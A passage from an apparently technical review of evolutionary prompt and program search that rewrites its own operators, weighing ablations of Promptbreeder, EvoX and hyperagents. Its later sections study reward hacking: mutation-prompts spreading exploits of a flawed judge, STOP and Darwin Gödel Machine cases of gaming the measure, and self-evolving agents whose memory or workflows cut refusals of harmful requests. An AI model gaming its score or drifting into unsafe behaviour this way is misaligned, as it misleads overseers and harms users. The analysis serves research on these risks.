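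The largest difference is that most systems record the best candidate and return it, so in the two-prompt example the user would still receive the better prompt. Proposal bias then matters because it can keep good candidates from being generated at all. If the model writes the best program once in a million attempts, a run of 10,000 attempts has about a 1% chance of finding it.

The formula therefore cannot predict the result of a real run, but it shows which way the bias pushes and that better scoring and a less biased operator are separate remedies.

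### Rewriting the operator changes the bias

The formula also assumes that π₀ stays the same, but π₀ changes when the search rewrites its mutation-prompts, because the wording affects what the model writes. The four instructions in the table above led to very different sets of programs, even though the model and starting program were the same.

Suppose the model writes the worse of the two prompts nine times out of ten under mutation-prompt A, as before, and half the time under mutation-prompt B. At β = 20, the search holds the worse prompt 77% of the time with A and 27% of the time with B, even though the evaluator is the same.

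If the search used A and B equally often, it would hold the worse prompt 46% of the time. But the language model also writes the mutation-prompts, and it has preferences about those too. If it wrote a new mutation-prompt for each step and chose A's wording four times as often as B's, the search would hold the worse prompt 63% of the time. The model's bias then affects the result twice, first when it writes the mutation-prompt and again when it uses it to rewrite the prompt. Using a different model to write the mutation-prompts would help only if that model had different preferences.

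Compounding is not inevitable, because a model might happen to prefer instructions that make its rewrites more varied, or selection could favour B if B's children scored better. But a system like Promptbreeder gives mutation-prompts only weak credit for the results they produce, so the model's preferences can strongly influence the search. Gurkan and colleagues kept the instruction fixed within each chain, so their results do not show what happens when the model rewrites it as well.

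### Promptbreeder's best mutation-prompts

Promptbreeder, by Fernando and colleagues, provides the best available evidence about the wording of evolved instructions. It lists the six mutation-prompts with the highest success rates in a run on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The success rate is how often a mutation-prompt produced a better task-prompt when the system applied it.

| Mutation-prompt | Success rate | Closest text supplied by the researchers |
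|---|---|---|
| "Please summarise and improve the following instruction" | 24.13% | The fixed hyper-mutation prompt, which spells "summarize" with a z |
| "Simplify this instruction by breaking it up into separate sentences", with a request for simple wording | 17.8% | None |
| Explain the instruction to a child "as a really good teacher" | 16.2% | A seed mutation-prompt, with one word changed |
| "Simplify this instruction as if you are teaching it to a child" | 10.0% | None, though two seeds also mention explaining to a child |
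| "100 hints" | 4.3% | Part of the request "A list of 100 hints:" |
| "A list of 100 hints" | 3.4% | The whole of that request |

So four of the six are nearly identical to text that a person wrote before the run began. The search may really have produced the other two, though one of them resembles existing seeds.

Some evolved task-prompts also contained text from the system's own requests. For StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, the best task-prompt begins with "OUTPUT MUTANT =", followed by a sensible instruction. On a task that asks for the first letter of a word, one evolved task-prompt was "A List of Responses in descending order of score", followed by a remark about which response was best. The quoted phrase is the false label that the rank-and-index operator puts on its list of prompts. The unit containing this task-prompt also included worked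 examples, and it scored 100%. On SVAMP, another set of maths problems, one task-prompt was a request for the history, impact and current status of "[PROMPT1]", which closely follows an example in one of the seed mutation-prompts.

Some text survived the search even though it misdescribed the task. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, but the researchers described it as a "multiple choice math word problem", apparently copying the description from another dataset. The best evolved strategy still used that description word for word as its first task-prompt and scored 85.4%. Selection evidently put little pressure on this part of the wording.

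### Leakage, selection or copying

Much of this text simply leaked in from the requests. Fernando and colleagues mention that their version of PaLM 2-L was not instruction-tuned, so it had no extra training to follow instructions and mainly continued whatever text it received. Such a model can easily repeat a label or heading from the request as if it were part of the answer. When the system asks for a better mutation-prompt, the request contains the hyper-mutation prompt, which the model can repeat in the same way. Models trained to follow instructions should make this mistake less often.

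Leakage does not explain every case, because neither of the operators that write new mutation-prompts has "A list of 100 hints" in its request. The model may have produced the phrase independently, or the system may have recorded another operator's text as a mutation-prompt. If the system did misrecord the text, the last two rows of the table provide no evidence about evolved instructions.

"Summarise and improve" may also have been selected because it works. It is a reasonable way to ask for a better prompt, and its 24% success rate was twice that of direct mutation as a whole. But the list ranks mutation-prompts by success, not by how many units carried them, so it does not show that this one spread. It must also have been used only a small number of times, because a run of 500 to 1,000 children applies mutation-prompts only about 220 to 440 times across the whole population. If the best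 one had 30 uses, its success rate would have a standard error of about 8 points, and its lead over second place could easily be luck. Even an exact copy of a task-prompt, rescored on new questions, would count as an improvement more than 24% of the time.

Third, some text may persist because the process tends to copy it, whether or not it helps. Suppose a unit's mutation-prompt has become "Please summarise and improve the following instruction". The next time the system revises it, the request contains the same sentence twice, once as the instruction to follow and once as the text to improve. The model will probably return something very similar, so this mutation-prompt tends to survive revisions that would change others.

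Task-prompts can spread in a similar way in the few-shot runs. The model sometimes repeats the task-prompt while it works through a question. If the answer is right, the system can save the working, including the repeated text, as an example. Saved examples from several runs contain such repetitions. The Lamarckian operator may later show one of these examples to the model and ask what instruction led to it, and the model can then write the old text into a new task-prompt. The text can spread this way without improving the answers, as long as it doesn't make them wrong.

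A reasonable reading is that leakage brought in most of the text and weak selection failed to remove it. Fernando and colleagues do not report how often each phrase appeared over time, so it is unknown whether copying also made the text more common. Two further runs would help settle the question. One would replace the hyper-mutation prompt with an equivalent in unusual words. If the best mutation-prompts then contained those words, the original result was mostly leakage. The other would choose winners at random and count the same phrases. If a phrase became just as common without selection, the score could not explain why it spread.

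### What Promptbreeder does about it

Fernando and colleagues warn that a model that keeps prompting itself can diverge, which they call derailment, or get stuck in an attractor, a small set of texts that it keeps returning to. They saw both when they fed the model's output back to it with no other context, and higher sampling temperatures made attractors easier to escape. Gurkan and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, the lowest starting value in Promptbreeder, and most of their chains still got stuck.

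Promptbreeder's fresh hints work against these failures, and so do its three measures for stuck runs: random characters, fitness sharing and the evolving temperature. The system also helps by filtering the lists of task-prompts it shows the model, dropping any prompt that is more than 0.95 similar to another entry, where 1 is a perfect match.

That filter compares only task-prompts, so it doesn't stop one mutation-prompt from filling the population. Zero-order hyper-mutation can break up near-identical mutation-prompts, because it generates new ones without using the old ones. But its 39 thinking styles are fixed and the same model writes the new mutation-prompts, so the preferences that produced the near-copies remain.

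## Whether evolving the operator improves the results

The most direct way to test whether an evolving operator helps is to run the same search with the operator frozen and compare the results. Several teams have run similar comparisons, but freezing the operator often removes other things too, such as extra calls to the language model or extra information in its prompts. A difference in results may therefore not be due to the evolving operator alone.

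### Removing parts of Promptbreeder

Fernando and colleagues removed four parts of Promptbreeder, one at a time: the Lamarckian operator that infers an instruction from a correct solution, the model-written task-prompts at the start of a run, the random choice of seed mutation-prompts, and hyper-mutation. Each run had 10 units and 200 evaluations, compared with 50 units and at least 1,000 evaluations in the main experiments. They do not say how many times they repeated each run.

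The version without hyper-mutation replaced it with direct mutation, which wrote a fresh hint half the time and rewrote the task-prompt with the unit's existing mutation-prompt the other half. Units in this version still inherit different seed mutation-prompts, and selection can favour some of these prompts over others. The comparison therefore tests whether rewriting mutation-prompts helps, but not whether inheriting them does.

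Removing any of the four parts made the results worse in nearly all cases, and the model-written starting prompts mattered most. The researchers measured how often the reduced version scored higher than the full one at the same stage of the run, which doesn't show how large the difference was.

The runs were also very small. 200 evaluations allow 100 tournaments, each producing one child. Only about 22 children come from hyper-mutation, and about 11 carry a revised version of an inherited mutation-prompt. In a population of ten, a single lucky unit can take over in three or four generations.

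The one exception was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the system did better when every unit started with "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:" than when each drew a mutation-prompt from the seed list. This is the wording of the hyper-mutation prompt, which was also the most successful mutation-prompt in the main GSM8K run. It may have done well in that run because it works, as well as because the model copied it from the requests. A designer could therefore have had part of the benefit by choosing one good instruction and keeping it fixed.

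The researchers ran a further test on ETHOS, the hate-speech benchmark, with the task description reduced to "Solve the Problem".

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 81.6% |
| Without the Lamarckian operator | 64.6% |
| With the Lamarckian operator as the only one of the four parts | 68.7% |
| The same, with hyper-mutation restored | 70.4% |
| The same, with random seed mutation-prompts restored as well | 73.7% |

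The Lamarckian operator matters most here because the description no longer includes the task. The system has to infer the task from correct answers, so the 17-point drop mainly reflects lost information about it. Restoring hyper-mutation added only 1.7 points. Even with 500 test questions, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points, so this gain could be due to chance. Hyper-mutation might have added more if the other parts had already been in place, but the experiment did not include that order.

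### What the success rates measure

Fernando and colleagues also recorded how often each operator produced a child that scored higher than its parent in one GSM8K run.

| Operator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Zero-order hyper-mutation | 42% |
| Lineage | 26% |
| First-order hyper-mutation | 23% |
| Estimation of distribution, rank and index | 12.7% |
| Direct mutation | 12% |
| Estimation of distribution, plain list | 10.7% |
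| Lamarckian | 6.3% |

They take these figures as evidence that every operator matters, including hyper-mutation. But an operator's success rate does not show how the search would perform without it. For example, the Lamarckian operator has the lowest success rate in this table, yet removing it reduced performance on ETHOS the most.

Zero-order hyper-mutation has a clear lead, succeeding in 42% of uses, but it ignores the inherited mutation-prompt, so its lead cannot come from improvements that built up over generations. First-order hyper-mutation revises the inherited prompt, so it should have benefited if mutation-prompts had been getting steadily better, but it succeeded in only 23%. Each operator had roughly 55 to 110 uses, which gives the 42% figure a standard error of 5 to 7 points, so the gap is probably real, at least for this run.

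The success rates also don't separate improving a prompt from leaving it unharmed, since even an exact copy of a prompt with 80% accuracy would succeed about 46% of the time. If every child lost the same amount of accuracy, success rates of 42%, 23% and 12% would correspond to losses of about 0.6, 3.7 and 6.2 percentage points. The operator at the top of the table may simply do the least damage. For example, a mutation-prompt that the model has just written from the problem description might make the task-prompt more like that description again, which was already a reasonable prompt.

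Comparing first-order hyper-mutation with direct mutation seems a better test of whether rewriting the mutation-prompt helps, since both can start from the same inherited one. First-order hyper-mutation did better, but the figure for direct mutation seems to combine two operators, one that rewrites the task-prompt and one that discards it and writes a fresh hint. If fresh hints succeeded 2% of the time and task-prompt rewrites 22%, the combined rate would be 12%, and revising the mutation-prompt first would have almost no advantage over rewriting the task-prompt directly.

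### Program search with and without an evolving operator

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with and without meta-prompt evolution on the search for faster ways to multiply matrices, using three random seeds. The full system did better. But removing meta-prompt evolution also removed the extra guidance that the model writes for its own requests, and this guidance could help even if the system never selected or inherited it. A stricter control would have the model write new guidance for each request and discard it afterwards.

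Assumpção and colleagues tested the contribution of each component of CodeEvolve, but they emphasize that the components reinforce one another, which makes it similarly hard to assign a gain to any one of them. Switching off the step that writes new prompts also removes its random choice of parents and inspirations, its omission of ancestors and its extra model call. To isolate the new prompt's effect, a control would keep the random choices and still leave out ancestors, but reuse an old prompt.

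Liu and colleagues compared EvoX with other systems on 196 tasks: 8 mathematical problems, 6 problems in running computer systems, and 182 algorithmic and research problems. They gave each open system 100 iterations per task and averaged three runs for the main tables, which cover the mathematical and computer systems problems. On the 172 problems of the Frontier-CS benchmark, EvoX's median score was 75.5, 34% higher than OpenEvolve's. But OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve also differ from EvoX in their archives, requests and selection rules, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the evolving strategy.

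The closest control keeps EvoX's initial random strategy for the whole run. Liu and colleagues ran it on the 14 maths and systems tasks with both GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, for 28 comparisons. EvoX had the better average in 26 of them. The exceptions were a data-transfer problem with GPT-5 and a database-query problem with Gemini. This result would be very unlikely if changing the strategy made no difference, even though comparisons that share a task are not fully independent.

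The benefit varied widely. In the signal-processing problem described earlier, the average with Gemini rose from 0.553 to 0.735. In 11 of the 28 comparisons, the two averages differed by less than 1%, though a small difference can still matter in packing problems where the best known result is hard to beat.

It is less clear whether the gains came from strategies that the model invented. The random control always asks for a free-form change, while EvoX can also choose its other two operators. In Ashizawa and colleagues' experiment with prompts, choosing at random from a menu of advice gave most of the improvement, and random choice among operators could similarly explain much of EvoX's gains. A control that picked at random among EvoX's three operators would help settle this.

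An equal budget of 100 programs also does not mean equal use of the model. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded, EvoX made about 2.0 model calls per program and OpenEvolve about 1.2. EvoX's use was not unusually high, since GEPA and ShinkaEvolve made about as many calls or more. In addition, GPT-5 wrote EvoX's strategies even when Gemini wrote the programs, while the control with Gemini used no second model.

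Three runs are also too few to separate systems with similar scores. In Liu and colleagues' main results, EvoX with GPT-5 averaged 0.711 on signal processing, but an appendix gives 0.658 for the same system and model. GEPA scored 0.689 in both places, so it ranks second in the main results and first in the appendix.

Liu and colleagues used stronger starting strategies on the problem of placing points to avoid small triangles. They ran four established strategies unchanged, including one that keeps refining a few of the best programs and one that preserves a grid of different solutions. They then let EvoX start from each and rewrite it. Every EvoX run finished with a higher score than the corresponding fixed run. This is a better comparison than the random control because a sensible designer might use these strategies, but it covers only one task.

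### Freezing the modifier in a hyperagent

Zhang and colleagues tested a version of their hyperagents in which the initial meta agent made every edit, so that only the task agent, which solves the problems, could improve. They also tested a version without an archive, and two forms of the older Darwin Gödel Machine. They ran each version five times, for 100 iterations per run. In each run, the system had to learn both to predict which papers a conference had accepted and to write reward functions for training a simulated robot. The table gives median scores on separate test tasks, with 95% confidence intervals.

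| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Evolving meta agent | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Meta agent frozen at the start | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Evolving meta agent, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as designed for coding | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |

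The evolving meta agent did much better than the frozen one in both fields, but the robot task is the more informative comparison. In paper review, the first task agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and a program that always replied "reject" in the right format would have done far better. The frozen meta agent usually failed to fix even the format, since its median score was still zero after 100 iterations. The gap of 0.71 in paper review therefore comes from comparing the evolved meta agent with an extremely weak one.

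Comparing an evolving modifier with a well-designed fixed one is a harder test. The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine partly provides this comparison, since its coding agent evolves but its hand-written procedure does not. The hyperagents had higher medians in both fields, but neither difference was statistically significant. On the coding benchmark, for which the older system was designed, both systems started at 0.140 on the training problems. After 80 iterations, the hyperagents reached 0.340 and the older system 0.380. The evolving modifier did about as well as one that people had fitted to the task, which is useful when nobody has the time or knowledge to fit one by hand. These results do not show that evolution finds better modifiers than people do.

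The statistics rest on few runs. Zhang and colleagues report p < 0.05 for the comparison with the frozen meta agent, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. If the test pairs the five runs, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.03 one-sided and 0.06 two-sided, so the result could reach p < 0.05 only if the test was one-sided and all five differences had the same sign.

Runs with the same number of iterations may also use different amounts of computation. Each iteration is limited only by time, so an evolved meta agent can change how many model calls it makes, how often it retries and how much it reads before editing. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the edits in a run of 100 iterations use about 33 million tokens (word fragments). If evolved meta agents used many more tokens than the frozen one, some of their advantage would come from doing more work per iteration.

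### Moving an evolved modifier to a new task

Zhang and colleagues also used hyperagents from the paper-review and robot runs to develop a grader for solutions to olympiad maths problems. They ran the 50-step trial described earlier, with the meta agent frozen, and transferred each hyperagent's two parts separately to see which one produced the benefit. The table gives the median improvement over five runs.

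| Transferred part | Improvement in test score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

The evolved meta agent accounted for nearly all of the gain. This is the strongest evidence so far that an operator can acquire a skill useful outside the run in which it evolved. The meta agent could not change during the test, had never worked on this task, and in the third row started from the same simple task agent as the control. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had a median improvement of 0.0 in a similar transfer.

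It is less certain what the meta agent had learned. Zhang and colleagues point to the records of past scores and the written notes that the hyperagents had developed. But part of the gain may come from fixing a fault in the first maths grader's output format, which the meta agents had already dealt with in their earlier runs. Once the format is right, the underlying language model may be able to grade many solutions without further help. Correcting the first grader's format by hand and retesting it would show how much of the 0.62 came from this repair.

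The advantage also shrank in longer runs. When the meta agent could keep evolving for 200 iterations, hyperagents that started with the transferred program reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not significant. Transfer seems to have given the search a head start without raising the level it could eventually reach.

In another experiment, the researchers combined a transferred meta agent with an existing, expert-written grader that already handled formats correctly. After 200 iterations, the score on the 100 test problems rose from 0.670 to 0.700, and accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601. These gains are much smaller than those from a broken starting point. The experiment also had no comparison run with a frozen or untrained meta agent on the same grader, so it is unclear what the evolved meta agent added.

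Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". The benchmarks were finite, and many parts of the system stayed fixed. Self-acceleration would require later meta agents to make improvements faster than earlier ones did from comparable starting points, and to keep doing so over many rounds. A successful transfer shows at most one such step.

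### How well simpler searches do

Even if an evolving operator beats a frozen one, a much simpler method might do just as well. Pelleriti and colleagues' dataset, EvoTrace, gives some idea of where the gains in program search come from. It contains complete records of 121 runs of OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX. Each run used one of five language models and had 100 iterations on one of 16 problems, 6 mathematical and 10 from programming contests. Only EvoX, which accounts for 30 of the runs, rewrites its search strategy.

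The repeated lines mentioned earlier, about 30% of all lines added, typically returned five iterations after they were deleted. The main text describes these lines as identical, but according to the appendix, the count also includes lines that differ only in numbers, comments or spacing, so the share of exact copies is probably lower. The share of repeated lines grew during 118 of the 121 runs. Some growth is expected because a longer history contains more deleted lines to match.

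The pattern was stable across the four systems, so EvoX's changing strategy does not seem to prevent it. The designer's choice of output format had a much larger effect on one part of the pattern. On one contest problem, reused lines with altered numbers made up 20% of the changed code when a DeepSeek model returned only its edits, and 2% when it rewrote the whole program.

Pelleriti and colleagues then asked how much of the progress on mathematical problems came from adjusting numbers. They took 36 programs from the middle of runs and had a language model pick out constants worth tuning, such as step sizes and numbers of restarts. Without changing the program's structure, they tuned these constants over 24 evaluations using Bayesian optimization, a standard method that uses earlier results to decide which values to try next.

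Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. The researchers compared 15 of the tuned programs with the final best program from the evolutionary run, and 13 matched or beat it. In the most extreme case, evolution reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886.

Tuning cannot replace the whole run, because it still depended on the search to find the program's structure. But strategies in systems like EvoX often turn to small refinements near the end. If 24 evaluations of ordinary tuning can match the later stages of a run, an evolved strategy should have to beat a control search that switches to tuning at the same point.

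In the records, tuning numbers was the most common kind of edit, but edits that changed the algorithm or brought in a software library were more likely to raise the score. An operator that proposed more of the latter two kinds might improve the search. An inherited operator would have few chances to develop, though, because the final best program had a median of only six ancestors on mathematical problems and four on contest problems.

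Pelleriti and colleagues also cite *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026), which showed that simple methods can match elaborate evolutionary systems. Liu and colleagues' own figures, which cover six computer-systems tasks with two language models each, also show the fixed random strategy with a better average than OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve in 6 of 12 comparisons. Beating these three systems is therefore a less demanding test than it appears, and papers on new systems that rewrite their operator should also report the fixed random strategy as a control.

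### The missing test

None of these experiments fully separates the effect of a better operator from the effects of a better population, a larger budget or a lucky run. A suitable test would save the evolved operators and use them unchanged in new searches.

In the first part, each search would start from a fresh population and keep one operator throughout. Some searches would use an operator from the end of an earlier run, and others would use the seed operator. Two more groups are needed to identify the cause of any difference. One would use operators that the model had rewritten just as many times, but with winners chosen at random. The other would use the best of the same number of operators generated from scratch. If evolved operators beat the seeds but not the randomly selected ones, rewriting helped but selection did not. If they did no better than the best operator generated from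 scratch, inheritance added nothing. Promptbreeder's success rates are slight evidence for this second outcome.

The second part would test early and late operators on both early and late populations. Suppose the late operator gains 9 points on an early population where the early operator gains 6, and both gain 1 point on a late population. The late operator would then be better in general, and the original run would have finished slowly because of the population. If each operator instead did best on the population from its own stage, an operator's value would depend on when it is used. For EvoX, a strategy copied from the end of one run could then do harm at the start of another.

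In the third part, each operator would rewrite the same saved parents many times. Pelleriti and colleagues have already built software that can rerun saved requests. For each of 36 cases in which a search had found a new best program, they sent the original request to a model ten more times. The new programs were almost never identical to the originals, and the median result was 76% of the original score. Finding a new best program is therefore partly luck, and an operator's quality depends on the whole range of children it tends to produce. Scoring those children on new questions would also avoid rewarding prompts that happened to suit one batch.

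The budget would have to include every model call, token and evaluation, including those used to evolve the operator and those spent on failed attempts to write one. If evolving the operator takes the equivalent of 100,000 answers and the evolved operator saves 20,000 answers in each later search, it breaks even after five searches. For a single task, the fixed operator would still use less compute.

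The test would need far more runs than most of these studies had. If final scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, an experimenter would need about 36 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points at the usual 5% significance level. With three runs of each, the difference would have to be about 7 points for the same chance of detection.

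## What happens when the score is flawed or can itself be changed

A candidate can score higher without being better, a possibility that most of the comparisons so far have left out. The test set may be too small, or a language model acting as judge may give higher scores to answers that use certain words, whether or not those answers are right. Selection then favours candidates that exploit the flaw, which researchers call reward hacking.

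### How an instruction could spread an exploit

With a fixed mutation operator, an exploit enters the search in one candidate and can spread because that candidate scores well and its descendants usually keep the exploit. If the operator is inherited, a mutation-prompt that encourages the exploit can also spread it, by leading the model to write it into later children, including those whose parents never had it.

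This argument is based on how the systems work, and none of the experiments below tests it directly. Suppose a judge gives extra marks for confident wording. The original mutation instructions lead to 1% of rewrites asking for such wording, while an evolved mutation-prompt, "Rewrite the instruction so that the answer sounds authoritative", raises that to 50%. The designer notices and deletes every task-prompt that asks for confidence, but leaves the mutation-prompts unchanged.

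If Promptbreeder produced 25 children per generation using the original instructions, the exploit would reappear about once every four generations. If every unit carried the evolved mutation-prompt instead, the exploit would reappear in about three children after one generation, even though only two of the nine operators apply an inherited mutation-prompt unchanged.

The danger also depends on operator credit. Promptbreeder barely selects mutation-prompts for their effects, so it would only weakly favour one that helps exploit a flawed score. STOP tests each improver by how much it raises the score, which rewards exploiting a flaw as readily as solving the task. Better operator credit therefore makes a flawed evaluator more dangerous. But if an exploit is easy to find, a fixed operator will soon find it too, and ordinary inheritance will spread it. Selection for operators that produce exploits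 matters most when the exploits are rare or easily destroyed by rewriting.

Even optimizers with fixed instructions exploit flawed scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimizer that rewrote a prompt to suit its judge's preferences, which raised the score without adding anything of substance. *PrefPO* (2026) compares its optimizer with another, TextGrad, on prompts whose answers must meet checkable conditions. A judge model flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts as hacks, 37% of PrefPO's and 12.8% of the original prompts.

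The judge flags even some of the original prompts because the line between a hack and a legitimate instruction is unclear. One prompt asks for startup ideas for developing regions and requires an answer in English. The evaluation does not check the language, so the judge counts the requirement as a possible hack. The gap between the two optimizers is still large. They differ in more than their rewriting instructions, but the result makes it plausible that changing the mutation operator could change how much a search exploits flaws in its score.

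### Private tests of evolved programs

Pelleriti and colleagues checked programming-contest solutions for a milder problem, overfitting. For 30 run-problem pairs across ten problems, they used private tests to compare the starting program with the program that had the best public score at the end of the run. They counted a run as overfitted if its public score rose and its private score fell.

| System | Runs scored | Both scores rose | Private score fell by up to 200 rating points | Private score fell by more than 200 |
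|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The private score did not change in the remaining runs. According to the paper's main text, two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but in these counts from its appendix, three did: EvoX (38%), OpenEvolve (33%) and ShinkaEvolve (33%).

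OpenEvolve's large private gain and ShinkaEvolve's loss, mentioned earlier, came from a single problem. On other problems, OpenEvolve lost 1,995 points and ShinkaEvolve gained 2,194, so neither generalizes reliably. Pelleriti and colleagues found that the problem predicted overfitting better than the system did. On one problem, three of the four systems lost private points.

EvoX, the only one of the four that rewrites its search strategy, had the highest share of overfitted runs, but its three losses were only 1, 3 and 45 points. Its searches improved the public score but barely changed the private one, and no run raised both. GEPA, which never changes its request, had a similar record, with one run in seven improving both scores, so the evolving strategy is not an obvious cause.

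These runs are weak evidence about inherited exploits. EvoX overfitted in 38% of its eight runs and the other three systems together in 6 of 22, or 27%, but eight runs are far too few to distinguish those rates. EvoX's strategies also specify parents and broad kinds of change, with no advice about the problem itself, so they are less able than a mutation-prompt to encourage a particular exploit.

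### Unintended change in self-evolving agents

A score can also leave out something the designer cares about. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied how agents that improve themselves can become less safe without anyone intending it. It tested changes to the model's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the arrangement of model calls that produces an answer).

In the weight experiments, models trained on tasks they had generated themselves became less safe. The decline was gradual in the two models the researchers tracked over 200 training steps. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes trained models that carry reward hacking over to new tasks and evaluators. But training changes the model itself, whereas a mutation-prompt affects only the requests that contain it.

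The workflow experiment is closer to evolving an instruction because the model's weights stayed fixed. A search procedure called AFlow started with a single model call and improved the workflow over 20 rounds on ordinary coding problems. When the researchers then requested harmful code, the original workflow refused 36.3% of the requests and the evolved one refused 5.6%.

The evolved workflow made three separate attempts at each answer and then used the model to combine them into one. Although the workflow looked harmless, Shao and colleagues found that the last step tended to pick the more detailed attempt, even when it was more harmful.

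The individual attempts may not have become less safe. If each still refused 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, all three would refuse 0.363³ ≈ 4.8% of the time, which is close to the observed rate. This is a rough check, because the attempts probably weren't fully independent. Either way, AFlow selected workflows by coding accuracy, which did not measure refusals. The workflows it evolved were solutions, and its method of rewriting them did not change.

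An agent's memory resembles the meta-prompts in program search because the model writes both, and both go into its later requests. In one experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds on software problems and summarized the strategies that had worked. With these summaries in its context, its refusal rate on harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the rate to 66.9%. A control with unrelated notes of the same length would separate the effect of the strategies' content from the effect of the extra text.

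The closest case to an inherited exploit came from a simulated customer-service agent. Its behaviour was stable until about round 60 of 100, when it suddenly became much less safe. In the preceding ten rounds, a flawed score had given it a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund. The stored record of that refund then led it to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. But this agent had one growing memory rather than a population of competing instructions, and each check used only ten queries.

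*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also tests memory and tools separately, and describes how agents store highly rated interactions and later retrieve them as guides. Again, this changes the agents' memory and involves no inherited variation operator.

STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine both have modifiers that evolve. Some of STOP's improvers tried to exploit their scoring, and the Darwin Gödel Machine paper also reports a case of gaming the measure. These individual cases cannot show whether exploits were more common than they would have been with a fixed modifier.

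### Letting the search edit its selection rule

Most of these systems keep both the scores and the rule for choosing parents outside the search's control. In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues let their hyperagents rewrite that rule. Each run began by choosing parents at random, then used whatever selection code the newest program in the archive contained.

The first program averaged 0.030 on the test tasks in paper review and robot rewards. The score reached 0.428 with random choice throughout, 0.491 with the editable rule, and 0.532 with the hand-written rule from the main experiments. Each figure comes from five runs, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

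Every run reinvented a version of a standard method called the upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus for programs with few children:

value = score + c · √(ln(N + 1) / (n + 1))

Here the score is on a normalized scale, n is the program's number of children, N is the total number of children for all programs, and c sets the size of the bonus. With c = 0.2 and N = 5, a program with a score of 0.60 and five children gets a value of about 0.71, which ranks it below a program with a score of 0.50 and no children, at about 0.77. Later versions added bonuses for diversity and for recent programs, and several runs increased exploration when progress slowed. Zhang and colleagues think these rules did worse than the hand-written one because they were complicated and sensitive to their settings.

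The evaluator still gave each program the same score as before, so the nominal objective had not changed. But the search now controlled how much that score affected reproduction, which is part of the effective objective. The bonus for recent programs could therefore cause trouble. Because the newest program supplies the selection rule, a rule that favours recent programs also favours the program that contains it, and could persist even if it made the search worse.

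### Letting the search write its own objectives

In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) let a language model write new objectives during a search for 3-SAT solvers. 3-SAT is the logic problem also used to test one of STOP's improvers. It is hard to know what to reward because solvers that are fast on small formulas can fail on large ones, and large formulas take a long time to test.

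One model call writes a solver, and another periodically writes an objective, a function that turns test results into a score. The first objective, written by a person, extrapolated from results on small formulas to formulas with 2,000 variables. The search ended with 414 solvers and 42 objectives. The later objectives mostly rewarded solvers for the largest formulas they had actually handled.

Each objective ranks all the solvers, and the system takes a weighted average of the ranks. Before scaling, the weight of an objective is

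w = max(τ, 0) · 0.9^a

where τ is its median rank correlation with the other objectives and a is how many rounds older it is than the newest one. An objective that mostly disagrees with the others gets no weight.

Suppose ranks run from 0 for the best solver to 1 for the worst. The only objective ranks solver X at 0.70 and solver Y at 0.35, so Y leads. Five rounds later, the model adds a second objective that ranks X at 0.10 and Y at 0.35. If the two objectives agree on most other solvers, they have the same positive τ, but the older one gets only 37% of the total weight because of its age. X's weighted average rank is now 0.32 and Y's is still 0.35, so X leads even though neither solver has changed.

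In this design the nominal objective changes during a run, so early and late scores are not comparable. The researchers therefore compared searches by a fixed measure, "reach", the largest formula size at which a solver handles more than half of 100 test formulas within its budget. Every search started from a solver with a reach of 453 variables.

| Objective used in the search | New solvers per run | Final reach |
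|---|---|---|
| Evolving objectives | 166 | 1,280 |
| Evolving objectives, without a model that reviews them | 166 | 905 |
| Fixed objective written by a person, two runs | 166 | 2,560 and 640 |
| Fixed objective written by a language model | 62 | 905 |
| Fixed share of formulas solved at 320 variables | 62 | 453 |
| Fixed average of log steps, two runs | 62 and 57 | 453 and 453 |

The researchers chose some of the fixed objectives because they had known faults, and those searches made no progress. One such objective, the share of 320-variable formulas solved, stops distinguishing between solvers once they can all solve formulas of that size. The person's fixed objective led to both the best result and a poor one. The table cannot show whether evolving the objectives helps on average, because each version had only one or two runs.

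The combined objectives did help with one flaw. The person's objective ranked solver 247 second because the solver's results on small formulas followed an almost perfect curve, although it had never been tested beyond 320 variables. The same objective ranked solver 340, which had handled 1,810 variables, only sixth. The combined objectives moved solver 247 down to 172nd.

Agreement between objectives is weaker protection than it seems, because the same language model wrote all but the first. A group of 23 similar objectives held 74% of the weight, and 90% after the reviewing model's adjustments. If they all overlook the same thing, the weighting increases the effect of that omission on the ranking. The ranking also decides which solvers are tested on larger formulas, so an underrated solver may never get the test results that would correct its rank.

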